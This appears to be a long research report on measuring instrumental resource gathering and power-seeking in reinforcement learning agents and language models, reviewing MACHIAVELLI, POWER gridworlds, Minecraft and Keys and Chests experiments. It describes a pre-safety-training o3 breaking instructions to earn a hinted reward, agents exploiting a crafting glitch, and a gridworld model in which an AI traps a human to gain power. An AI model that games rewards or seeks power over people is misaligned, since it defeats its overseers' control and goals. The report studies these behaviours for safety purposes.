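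Tarsney argues that the ranking problem matters less when an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to seek such power, unless getting it requires a large sacrifice or the agent already expects to do very well without it. A simple game can contain something like this, such as a master key that opens every room on the map. Most resources in a complicated game offer much less power, and gathering one usually means giving up time or safety that an agent would need for some other goal.

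## Experiments that change the reward

Researchers can vary the reward by training a new agent on each version, retraining one agent, or giving an unchanged agent a new goal. These methods differ in how much they show about any single policy.

### New agents, retrained agents and new goals

Training a new agent on each of many sampled rewards avoids behaviour carried over from earlier training, but each policy then faces only one reward. If agents rewarded for building a bridge dig ten ore and agents rewarded for lighting a lamp dig none, training has produced the behaviour each reward requires, but each agent may still be repeating a memorised sequence of actions.

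Retraining one agent on a new reward lets researchers follow a single network, but behaviour left over from the old reward then becomes the main difficulty. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents trained for 3 million steps on one object. Another 96 went through a second stage of the same length, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair.

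After the second stage, agents still favoured the features of their first goal, including features that the second goal lacked. This may be because the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the old preference never reduced the agent's reward. A miner retrained to light a lamp could similarly keep digging because digging used to be rewarded, even if ore is no use for lamps. Training some agents in the opposite order would help, because Brown and Young found that reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably when two goals shared a feature.

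Further training should gradually remove useless digging, so researchers need to measure it along the way. In the OLMo-3 experiment by Alparslan and colleagues, 13 of the 76 test items no longer drew an instrumental answer from the model by the end of reinforcement learning, but 3 items drew one for the first time. The overall rate hid those 3 items. A language model judged the answers, and near the peak a second judge agreed with it on only 55 percent of them. In a game, researchers can count the ore instead of relying on a judge.

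The third method is a frozen test that changes the agent's goal instead of applying a patch. It needs an agent that takes its goal as an input, which most Atari agents do not. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal-conditioned policy as one that chooses actions based on both the state of the environment and the agent's current goal. With the same weights, such an agent might dig up ore when its goal is a bridge but walk past it when its goal is a lamp.

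*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports a test of this kind on 500 tasks. The agent played with one goal for the first third of a lengthened episode and then received a different one. Its goal had never changed mid-episode in training, yet it scored almost exactly as well as the same agent with its memory reset at the switch. This suggests that an agent can switch goals without retraining. The experiment measured the agent's score but not what it gathered.

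Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals. A rat learns to do something for food, and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the standard predictions that a goal-directed rat will stop, because it no longer wants the food, and that a habitual rat will carry on. The review adds that an agent can store predictions of which states it will reach and combine them with whatever is rewarded now, so that it adapts quickly to a new reward but not to a change in how the world works. This complicates the test for game-playing agents too, because such an agent could give up ore as soon as its goal stopped requiring it but still keep walking to a sealed seam.

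Researchers can state a language model's new goal in words, but the model may not act on it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests of a version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. The model received a direct instruction and a hint that it would earn a reward for breaking that instruction by giving an odd number. It often followed the hint when the quantity on offer was labelled "reward" and increasingly when it was labelled "score", but not when it was labelled "cost" or "loss". Some of this behaviour continued even when the model was told explicitly that nobody wanted it. According to the post, researchers can't yet tell whether this model sought reward as an end or as a means to something else. So a model told to light a lamp might dig for ore because it guesses that the test rewards digging.

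### Gathering in proportion to need

An agent that gathers ore under every reward could be doing so because ore is useful, but it could equally be gathering out of fixed habit or for its own sake. To show that usefulness is the reason, the experiment has to include goals that ore doesn't help with, and the amount gathered has to rise and fall with what each goal needs.

Suppose an agent in the mining game can receive three goals and can reach 40 ore in an episode. Lighting a lamp takes no ore, forging a pick takes 3, and building a bridge takes 10. The figures below are invented.

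| Why the agent gathers | Lamp | Pick | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore helps with the goal | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Habit of digging ten times | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ore for its own sake | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only the bridge could not tell the first agent from the second. Real agents may also mix these patterns, which a simple formula can help to separate:

ore gathered under goal *g* = *a* + *b* × N(*g*)

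N(*g*) is the amount the best policy would gather under that goal. If *b* is close to 1 and *a* is close to 0, the agent gathers about as much as it needs. An agent that gathers 5, 8 and 15 ore also has a *b* of 1, but its *a* is 5, which needs another explanation, such as a habit.

For the comparison to work, the experiment should follow four rules:

- Ore itself should earn nothing under any of the goals, so that bug farming can't explain the digging.
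- Gathering should cost something, such as a small loss of points. If ore is free and lies on the agent's route, picking it up does no harm and says little about why the agent does it.
- Some goals should need no ore, some a little and some a lot. The agent must also have learned how to complete them.
- A random policy should play under every goal as a baseline.

The right cost is easy to calculate in a small game. In the earlier version of the mine, the agent needs 3 ore to win 12 points and γ is 0.9. If each ore costs *c* points, mining three times and then paying is worth 8.748 − 2.71*c*. A cost of 0.1 makes idle digging a mistake without changing how much ore the agent needs. Above about 3.2, the ore costs more than the win is worth, so an agent that gathers ore only to win should stop mining.

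A random baseline is needed because harder goals usually take longer, which gives an agent more time to dig ore by chance. If a random agent digs on a third of its steps, lights the lamp after about 10 steps, and still hasn't built the bridge after 100, it will have dug about 3 ore under one goal and 33 under the other. This looks like gathering in proportion to need, even though the agent chose its actions at random. Researchers can compare the tested agent's ore count under each goal with the random agent's count over the same number of steps.

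Separately trained agents could satisfy all these rules even if each one is following a script. A goal-conditioned agent provides better evidence about its policy, especially when it is tested on goals it wasn't trained on. If it trained on goals that need 0, 3 and 10 ore and then gathers 6 for a new goal that needs 6, it can't just have memorised the right number for each goal.

The closest published experiment to this test changes the level instead of the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through a grid to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, and its instructions explained what keys and doors did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. With the door removed and the key left in place, it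 collected the key in 17 percent of runs.

The drop from 100 to 17 percent is good evidence against an unconditional habit. But the model still took a useless key in about one run in six, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves on that grid were towards the key. On another grid, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions doesn't always override this association.

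The model could also have learned a simple rule from its training text, such as "if there is a door, fetch the key". Researchers could test this by moving only the goal square and keeping the door and key in place. A model that fetches the key in order to reach the goal should fetch it when the square is behind the door and ignore it when the square is on the near side.

### What gridworld calculations add

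In *Instrumental convergence*, part of a series of forum posts, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) sampled many rewards in gridworlds, small maps made of square cells. They calculated POWER, the average optimal value defined in the previous section, for one agent and then for two. Although the posts refer to "training" agents, the experiments use no neural networks. The policies come from value iteration, which works out the best action in every state by repeated calculation. The results therefore show which positions are valuable to agents that calculate correctly, not what a trained network would do.

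For the single agent, each cell's reward was a random number between 0 and 1. In a 31-cell maze, an agent that cared almost only about its next step had the most POWER at junctions, where it could choose between several neighbouring cells. An agent with a long planning horizon had the most POWER near the centre of the maze, where no reward was very far away.

The experiments with two agents were meant as a simple model of a human and a powerful AI. The calculation has several steps:

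1. Draw a reward function for each agent, with no connection between the two.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of rewards, and average the value that each agent can then expect from every combination of positions.

The human's policy is no longer the best one after the third step, because the AI has stopped moving at random. This represents an AI that learns much faster than people do.

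Harris and simonsdsuo then checked whether positions with high POWER for one agent had high or low POWER for the other. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER, where −1 would mean perfect opposition. The agents could share a cell in one version of the maze but not in the other.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
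| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' rewards were unrelated. The posts call this instrumental misalignment by default and conclude that agents with independent goals tend to compete over useful states. Short-sighted agents blocked each other when they stood next to each other, so both lost options and shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI, by contrast, had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

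The sampling method weakens the general claim. The researchers drew a separate reward for each of the 961 pairs of positions, instead of one for each cell. Whenever the AI or the human moved, the other therefore faced a completely new set of rewards. Each agent had preferences about where the other stood, so their interests could clash even when neither could touch or block the other.

If each agent instead cared only about its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither would affect the other. The human's POWER would depend only on the human's position, and the AI's POWER only on the AI's position, so the correlation over all 961 combinations would be exactly zero. The two negative correlations for agents that can share a cell therefore depend on how the experimenters defined unrelated goals. The corridor result is a more convincing example of competition, because there the AI gains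 a physical way to restrict the human. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

Agents in these gridworlds have no resources to carry, store or spend, so the results are more about useful places than gathering. The method would still help in designing a gathering experiment. The researchers released their code as POWERplay, a toolkit for estimating the instrumental value of states. Researchers could use a similar calculation on a small mine to work out N(*g*) for every sampled reward before training any networks, and then check the trained agents against those values.

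### MACHIAVELLI

Real games already have many different objectives, so nobody has to sample them. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, uses this variety. According to *BELLS* (2024), it contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with 572,322 annotated scenes. In each scene, the agent reads several paragraphs and picks one of a fixed set of actions. The annotations record changes in power as well as harms such as lying and trespassing.

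*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the power score as a combination of physical energy (in watts), money, effects on other people's well-being and social influence. The score sums these four measures over every scene in a run and averages the totals over several runs. Game points are measured separately, so researchers can compare how well an agent did with how much power it used or gained.

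*AI Deception* (2023) summarizes research in which reinforcement learning agents trained without ethical restrictions were the best at achieving their goals and behaved unethically most often. Pan and colleagues reported that these agents did worse than random play on morality and concern for well-being, and were less averse to power. This looks like evidence that agents with many different objectives seek power.

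However, the main results cover only 30 of the 134 games, and those 30 are not a random sample. Pan and colleagues selected games in which reward-maximizing agents scored badly on the behavioural measures, so that points and harms went together. Someone who set out to reproduce the benchmark objected that this builds the main finding into the choice of games. The objection seems right about the general claim, because results from these games can show that points and good behaviour can conflict, but not how common such conflict is across different objectives.

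The selection is an even bigger problem for a test of gathering, which needs games whose goals do not call for power. Those games are more likely to be among the 104 left out of the test set. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* narrows the set further, to the ten test games with the most ethical annotations.

The same critic pointed out that the comparison between reinforcement learning agents and language models was uneven. The reinforcement learning agents trained on each game, for about 500 plays by the critic's estimate and possibly 8,000. The language models had no training on the games and saw only the current scene, with no memory of earlier ones, which would make it hard for them to keep track of their money and save it.

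Even with all 134 games, it would be hard to separate need from other causes, because the games differ in their stories, available actions and opportunities to gain power as well as their objectives. Agents might gain more money in one game because its goal required money or because its author wrote more scenes with money in them. Researchers could avoid this by setting several objectives within one story, including some that money doesn't help with.

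### Training networks on random rewards

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, trained separate neural networks on many rewards within the same game to find cooperative strategies that ordinary training misses. Their method, reward-randomized policy gradient, draws many sets of random weights for a fixed list of rewarded events. It trains agents on each set, picks the agents that do best under the original reward, and trains those further.

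One of the games, Monster-Hunt, takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with two apples and a monster that chases the nearer of two agents. Eating an apple earns 2 points, and apples have no other use in the game. If the agents catch the monster together, each earns 5 points, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. The researchers varied all three numbers. When apples earned nothing and joint catches still earned 5, the two agents often moved to the same square and waited there for the monster.

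The researchers also trained one agent to adapt to different partners under the original reward. It ate an average of 3.3 apples per episode when its partner helped hunt the monster, and 13.6 when its partner only ate apples. The same policy gathered more apples when cooperative hunting, which earned more points, was not available. But apples again earned points directly, so this is evidence that the agent chose between two rewards, not that it gathered apples instrumentally.

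A simplified version of the online game Agar.io comes closer. Players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Mass earns points and also helps a player gain more mass, since larger cells have more opponents they can eat. The researchers varied the bonus for eating the other agent and how much the two agents shared their rewards. In the version with no penalty for losing mass, the agents ate an average of 1.2 to 2.6 small computer-controlled cells per episode, alone or with the partner nearby, across three of the sampled rewards.

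Under one fully shared reward, the smaller agent almost stopped hunting. It waited in a corner for its partner to eat it, which gave the partner all its mass and earned the pair a bonus. This is strong evidence that the agent had no general drive to keep mass. But it doesn't show that agents gather mass as a means when they have a use for it, because eating small cells earned points under all of these rewards.

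No published deep-learning experiment appears to have sampled many rewards, left the resource unrewarded, and counted how much of it agents gathered under each reward. Tang and colleagues, who randomized the reward weights in Monster-Hunt, had most of what this test needs. Their game could be changed so that apples earn nothing but an agent that has eaten two can catch the monster alone. Under the same random weights, apples would then be useful to some agents and not to others.

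## Whether gathered resources are spent

Researchers can track what an agent does with a resource after gathering it. An agent that digs ore to forge a pick should forge the pick once it has enough. If it stands beside the forge with a full bag and keeps digging, either it was not digging the ore for a pick or it has never learned to use the forge. This test requires only a record of what the agent held and what it did with it, so researchers do not need to patch the game or add a new reward.

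### Four measures

- Share spent: the units the agent uses up, divided by the units it gathers. For things that survive use, such as a ladder, researchers can count uses instead.
- Delay: the number of steps between the moment the agent could first have spent the resource usefully and the moment it does so.
- Unspent stock: what the agent still holds when the episode ends.
- Effect of stock: the change in win rate when the experimenter adds units to the agent's holdings, or removes some, and leaves everything else alone.

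Recordings of ordinary play are enough to measure the share of gathered resources an agent spends, the delay before it spends them, and the stock it leaves unspent. Measuring how stock affects the agent's behavior requires an intervention, but it can distinguish agents that look identical in recordings.

In the small mining game, the responsive network mines until it holds 3 ore, while the memorised routine mines three times regardless of how much ore it holds. Both spend all their ore without delay in ordinary play. If the experimenter starts them with 2 ore, the responsive network's expected return rises from 8.748 to 10.8, while the memorised routine's stays at 8.748 and it finishes with 2 ore unspent.

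Both agents win every time in that example, so the win rate alone would not show the difference. Where most agents win, the time to win is a better measure. Removing ore has a more visible effect. If one ore disappears just before the payment, the responsive network digs another, while the memorised routine tries to pay with 2 and fails.

The experimenter should add only amounts that the agent sometimes held in training, because an overfull bag may disrupt a network's play as badly as a recoloured paddle does. As a control, the experimenter can take ore out of the bag and put it straight back. A higher win rate with more stock shows only that the policy can use the resource. To find out whether the agent gathers the resource in order to use it, researchers also need to test whether it gathers less when it already has enough.

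### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players turn wood into tools, use them to mine better materials, and so on up to diamonds. OpenAI researchers trained agents to do this with a simulated keyboard and mouse. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch the agents found. It made an item appear in the inventory and triggered the reward for crafting it, but the agent couldn't use the item to make anything else, so its progress stopped.

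An agent that makes a crafting table only for the reward loses nothing if the table is a phantom, but one that has learned to make tools at a real table loses all the rewards those tools lead to. The size of that loss depends on the reward function. The one in the original paper, *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), offered up to 4 points in total for logs, planks, sticks and one crafting table, and up to 20 more for the items from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one. If the phantom item were the table, an agent capable of the whole sequence would give up 20 points to keep 1. An agent that had never made a tool would not have experienced that loss, so training would not teach it to stop exploiting the bug.

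The calculation is only an illustration, because the paper's description of its reinforcement learning runs doesn't mention the glitch. Its preliminary runs also used a flatter reward function, and the agents may have found the glitch under that function.

The published agents first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. Reinforcement learning then trained them to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The best agent compared with human players as follows:

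| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks. People who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe about four times in five, but the agent did so only about once in eight. It is more likely that the agent ran out of time, found fewer than three diamonds, or had not learned the last step than that it wanted diamonds for themselves. A pickaxe earned 8 points on top of the 8 for its three diamonds, so even an agent that cared only about points had reason to make one.

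The spending that did occur is also weak evidence of a plan, because almost every step earned points, including turning logs into planks and planks into sticks. To find out whether the agent looked further ahead, we need cases where it used resources in ways that earned no points themselves.

In the paper, the designers rewarded the agent for coal, torches and spare logs because they expected a player to find them useful. But it was rare for the agent to place its torches, burn coal as fuel or collect the spare logs. It seems to have made torches mostly for the reward. However, it did burn old wooden pickaxes as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. This earned no direct reward but helped it smelt iron, so it looks like genuine spending on a later goal, though the network may have copied the trick from human players in the videos.

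Discounting also weakened the agent's incentive to pursue distant uses. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 10,000 steps away counted for less than 0.01 percent of its value. People often take longer than that to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With a delay that long, nearly all of an iron pickaxe's value in training came from the 4 points it earned immediately.

### The key that came back

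In Montezuma's Revenge, keys open doors but also score points, so an agent might collect one for either reason. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent that collected a key they hadn't known it could get. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes, which scored 71,500, and began training near the end of that recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts from that point matched the recorded score, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game. It then scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes.

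Salimans and Chen say a key reappeared because of a feature of the game they had not known about. Nearly nine minutes into the agent's run, enough time had passed for the key to come back, which allowed the agent "to proceed in a different way from the demonstration". Some accounts instead say the agent made the key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the software that runs the old game.

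That wording suggests that the key opened something, but the published account doesn't identify what. It attributes the higher score to extra diamonds. So the key was probably useful for the agent's route, and it may also have earned points, but the account doesn't show how much each mattered.

A stock intervention could settle whether the key was useful, and this project could already run one because its training method restarted the game from saved states. Researchers could save the game just after the agent takes the key, delete the key in one copy, and let the agent play on from both. If a locked door stops the agent in the copy without the key, the key was useful. If the agent gets just as far without it, the key earned nothing except possibly points.

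Even when the agent used a key it had collected, luck may explain this more than foresight. Much of the agent's play followed the recording, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), adds that some training runs never succeeded. Salimans and Chen were unable to do enough runs to measure how consistent the results were, so it is unknown how often training would produce an agent that used the key.

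### Paying points to get more points

In most games, a trained agent loses nothing immediately by spending, but in Invest, one of the deceptive games by Anderson and colleagues, spending lowers the score at once. The player collects a few coins worth a point each, then can give points to any of three bankers. The chosen banker disappears and later returns with more. Immediate reward can't explain investing, because the immediate part of the value formula is negative and only the later part can make the move worthwhile.

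Anderson and colleagues tested planning programs, which choose moves by simulating what would happen next. They counted a run as a success if the program invested any amount without losing the game. The programs succeeded in 124 of 360 runs, with some investing every time and many never. These figures call for some caution because a second set of results, which adds ten runs for many of the programs, is inconsistent with the first. IceLab, for example, has 10 successes in 10 runs in the first set but 2 in 20 in the second.

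In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) then trained five neural network agents, from different random starts, on a version with fixed waiting times. They used A2C, a common reinforcement learning method. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives each investment's value at the moment of paying if γ is 0.99.

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Wait in steps | Discounted worth |
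|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 1.21 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | −0.95 |

The best strategy for the final score is to use all three bankers as often as possible. The trained agents used only Green and averaged 69.6 points. Of the six planning programs in the comparison, Return42 averaged 190.12, but the other five averaged between 1.0 and 17.53.

At this discount factor, paying Blue lowers the discounted return that the agents are trained to maximize, and it would do so unless γ were above about 0.992. The agents' failure to pay Blue therefore doesn't show that they misunderstood the investment. Before treating unspent stock as a sign of hoarding, researchers should check whether spending it would have increased the agent's discounted return. Discounting does not explain why the agents neglected Red, which is the best of the three in the table.

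At the start of training, the agents moved at random, stumbled into all three bankers and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss and gave up Blue, then Red and finally Green, and their scores fell. They returned to Green only later. A test halfway through training would have shown agents that collected coins and never spent them, although the same agents later invested regularly.

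After paying Green, each agent ran to a far corner, waited there, and ran back to invest again when the banker returned, although standing next to the banker would have been quicker. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk to the corner took about as long as the banker's absence, so the agent had probably come to associate the reward with touching the corner. They compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements while an automatic feeder fed them regardless of what they did.

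The agents therefore passed the spending test even though they were responding partly to a false cause. Their payments were instrumental, since they gave up 3 points and regularly got 5 back, but the walk to the corner was also instrumental from the agents' side. To separate the two, researchers could block the corner and see whether the agents still paid Green, or cut their balance to 2 points and see whether they collected another coin first.

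In Flower, another of the games, a seed is worth nothing at first and grows into a flower worth 10 points, so the player should wait before picking it. As the trained agents became faster at moving between flowers, they left the flowers less time to grow. Their scores dropped, though anyone counting only the flowers gathered would have thought the agents were steadily improving. They averaged 228.86 points, against 604.99 for the best planning program.

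### Food and tools in a foraging world

Real foragers have to manage several resources at once and remember where to find them. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a game called ForageWorld to study this with methods from animal research. The agent lives on a 96 × 96 grid and sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. It needs food, water and sleep, and predators can kill it. Food comes from cows, which gather in patches that run out and slowly refill.

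For each step, the reward is

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign is +1 if a level is above 5, −1 if it is below and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 a step, and one with a single level below 5 earns 0.3. The game therefore rewards holding food directly, which makes it a poor test of instrumental gathering overall. But the reward doesn't increase further above the threshold, so any extra food is useful only as a reserve. Eating enough to go from 7 to 8 food adds no immediate reward and only delays the moment when food drops too low.

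After training, the researchers froze the networks and put the agents in new arenas. The agents explored in widening loops, then started going straight back to food patches they had found. They ate about once every 95 steps. According to a statistical model of their choices, they preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. This is roughly what we would expect if they visited patches to get food safely, and it is evidence against their following a fixed route.

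Tools are the most interesting resource here because the reward function does not include them. About 20,000 updates into training, the agents suddenly began to travel further and make tools much more often, and their defence against predators then gradually improved. This fits instrumental acquisition, in which agents make tools because tools help them survive. The study didn't report what happens when agents lose their tools. Removing tools from some agents and comparing survival times would be a direct test.

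Simmons-Edler and colleagues also looked for planning inside the networks. They trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's past or future position from the activity of the network's memory. The decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They interpret this as implicit planning by a network with no built-in model of its world.

The decoder beat chance only when the network was also trained to output the agent's current position. Information about current position could be enough to predict some of the agent's later movement, because the agent tends to follow familiar routes. The study measured chance using the agent's average movement, which doesn't rule this out. A stricter comparison would use a decoder given only the current position and recent direction of travel. If a decoder using the network's activity still predicted the next patch better, the case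 for planning would be stronger.

In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that planning is hard to distinguish from simpler rules by behaviour alone. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, or it may be choosing each step from memory. A stock intervention would help answer the narrower question of whether the agent is going to a patch to eat. If researchers filled its food level on the way, an agent going there to eat should change course, perhaps towards water. One that carried on would be following a routine or going there for some other reason.

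### Resources that help without being spent

Sometimes an agent gathers a resource for a good reason and never uses it. Suppose an agent carries a healing potion through a dungeon where an ambush occurs in 5 percent of episodes. The potion saves the agent in an ambush and is useless otherwise. An agent that played perfectly would use the potion in only those 5 percent of episodes, so a researcher who looked only at how often it was used would wrongly conclude that the agent had no use for it.

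Removing the potion would lower the win rate by only 5 percentage points. If the rate fell from 90 to 85 percent, researchers would need nearly 700 episodes in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Staging the ambush with and without the potion is much quicker. Researchers should also calculate the share of resources spent only over episodes in which the agent had an occasion to spend them.

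Deterrence is harder to detect because a successful deterrent goes unused. In a strategy game where the opponent attacks only if it sees fewer than ten soldiers at the gate, an agent that keeps ten there may finish every game without losing a soldier. If the experimenter removes the soldiers but leaves their image on the opponent's screen, the win rate should barely change. If the opponent can see that the soldiers are gone, it should attack. The difference between the win rates in these two conditions measures how much the sight of the soldiers contributes to the agent's wins.

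An agent may also take a resource only to keep it from someone else. The hiders that pushed ramps out of the arena in the hide-and-seek game had no use for ramps themselves, so they spent none of what they gathered. A test for this motive has to change what the opponent can reach. Putting a ramp back within the seekers' reach should make the hiders lose more often, while adding a ramp that the seekers can never reach should not affect the results. Hiders that still went to fetch the added ramp would probably be collecting ramps from habit or for the ramps' own sake.

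Spending can wrongly suggest instrumental gathering when the trained network doesn't control it. In RAPH, the NetHack entry described earlier, a hand-written script chose when to eat, so the agent's meals are evidence of the programmers' plans, not of what the network had learned.

A network may be gathering resources instrumentally even if a script spends them. If the network earns gold and the script turns it into armour, training can reinforce earning gold because armour helps win games. Researchers could test this by making the script stop buying armour after the first suit, then training the network further. If gold brings no reward by itself and has no other use, a network that had collected it for armour should gradually learn to stop once it has enough for one suit.

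## Gathering more than can be used

A surplus test checks whether an agent gathers ore as a means or for its own sake, which patching the mine can't show. The test leaves the supply of ore unchanged but limits what the ore can be used for. If the agent keeps collecting when it already has enough for everything it could still do, the ore's usefulness no longer explains the collecting.

Surplus is the part of a stock that no remaining use could absorb:

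surplus = units held − the most units that the rest of the game could use up

If the result is negative, the surplus is zero. An agent with five keys and two locked chests left to open has a surplus of three. One more key would earn nothing now or later, so both parts of the value formula are zero and fetching it wastes time. In the small mining game, mining a fourth ore before paying lowers the value of the win from 12 to 10.8.

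The agent must be able to see how much it can use. If a dungeon has an unknown number of locked doors ahead, spare keys are a sensible reserve rather than a surplus. As in the tests that change the goal, gathering the spare units should also require the agent to give something up.

### Keys and Chests

In the maze game Keys and Chests, an agent adds a key to its inventory by walking over it. Walking over a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from an existing one and credit the idea to a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett.

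The researchers trained their agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so fetching every key was good play. They then tested the agent, without further training, on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it also tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner. When this happened, it kept trying for the rest of the episode and left the remaining chests shut.

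Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this was easier to learn than the real aim because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests, and the two went together in training.

The paper doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent took or how often it chased the icons. It plots the agent's average return, which was much lower in the mazes with many keys than in the training mazes. That gap is hard to interpret by itself, because the two kinds of maze may differ in how many chests an agent could possibly open.

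The detours lower the agent's discounted return because they delay the chests. Suppose the agent holds a key, and the last chest is 5 steps away and worth 1 point. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, going straight to the chest is worth 0.995. Spending 20 steps on a spare key first lowers this to 0.975, a loss of only 2 percent unless the episode ends before the agent gets back to the chest. Training would therefore have given the agent little incentive to avoid such detours, even if some training mazes had contained spare keys.

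Collecting keys early isn't always a mistake. If two chests are left and two keys lie close together, fetching both keys first may be the fastest way to open both chests. Researchers should therefore count the keys an agent takes beyond the number of chests left, instead of judging it by the order of its actions.

### Teaching an agent to stop

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game to study which kinds of training prevent this mistake. A mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze that contains either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. The true goal gives 1 point for each chest. The researchers also defined a rival goal that gives points for keys as well as chests, but never trained an agent on it. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys, but in most mazes with 10 keys the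 rival goal favours long detours to collect every key.

Standard training draws mazes at random from a fixed mix. When mazes with 10 keys were rare in the mix, the agents did badly on them by the true goal but well by the rival goal. The agents handled these mazes properly only once about 10 percent of the training mazes had 10 keys. In CoinRun, by comparison, moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels was enough to make a large difference.

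A few examples may not be enough because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best achievable. A policy that fails completely on 1 percent of mazes but is optimal on the rest loses at most 0.01, so training could easily settle on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. The proof shows only that a misguided policy can survive training.

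Their remedy is to let an adversary, a separate program, choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, where

regret = best possible return in the maze − the agent's return

An agent that wastes time on spare keys has high regret in mazes with 10 keys, so the adversary chooses more of those mazes until the agent improves. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available mazes.

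In practice, the results depended on how the adversary estimated regret. When the best possible return was calculated exactly, the most flexible adversary, which also edited mazes to create new ones, produced agents that coped with many keys at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

The other version estimated the best possible return as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the maze. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, but the agent has never scored above 1.5 and now averages 1.4 (invented figures). The true regret is 1.4 but the estimate is 0.1, so the adversary passes over a maze that the agent badly needs to practise. With this estimate, the flexible adversary did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary random training.

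The successful runs show that networks of this kind can learn to stop collecting keys when training gives them a reason to. The original agent is therefore less likely to have over-collected only because such a network can't compare the numbers of keys and chests. The runs also show that a surplus test is informative only if researchers know what the agent trained on, since an agent that has practised on many mazes with spare keys may have learned specifically to leave them alone.

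An agent trained among 10 chests may also get a low return in the test mazes because it is poor at reaching chests when there are only 3. A maze with 3 keys and 3 chests would be a useful control, since its chests are just as scarce but it has no spare keys. If the agent does well there and badly with 10 keys, the spare keys are the likely cause.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game called Monster Gridworld, in which the agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. Once the agent has eliminated all the monsters this way, any remaining shields are useless, so the best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters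 and on apples afterwards.

The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step ones. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so this agent had almost no training without them. In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and the agent with short training then kept collecting shields. Over 100 test episodes, it averaged more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

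The training reward distinguished apples from shields, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But always preferring shields scores well when there are always monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

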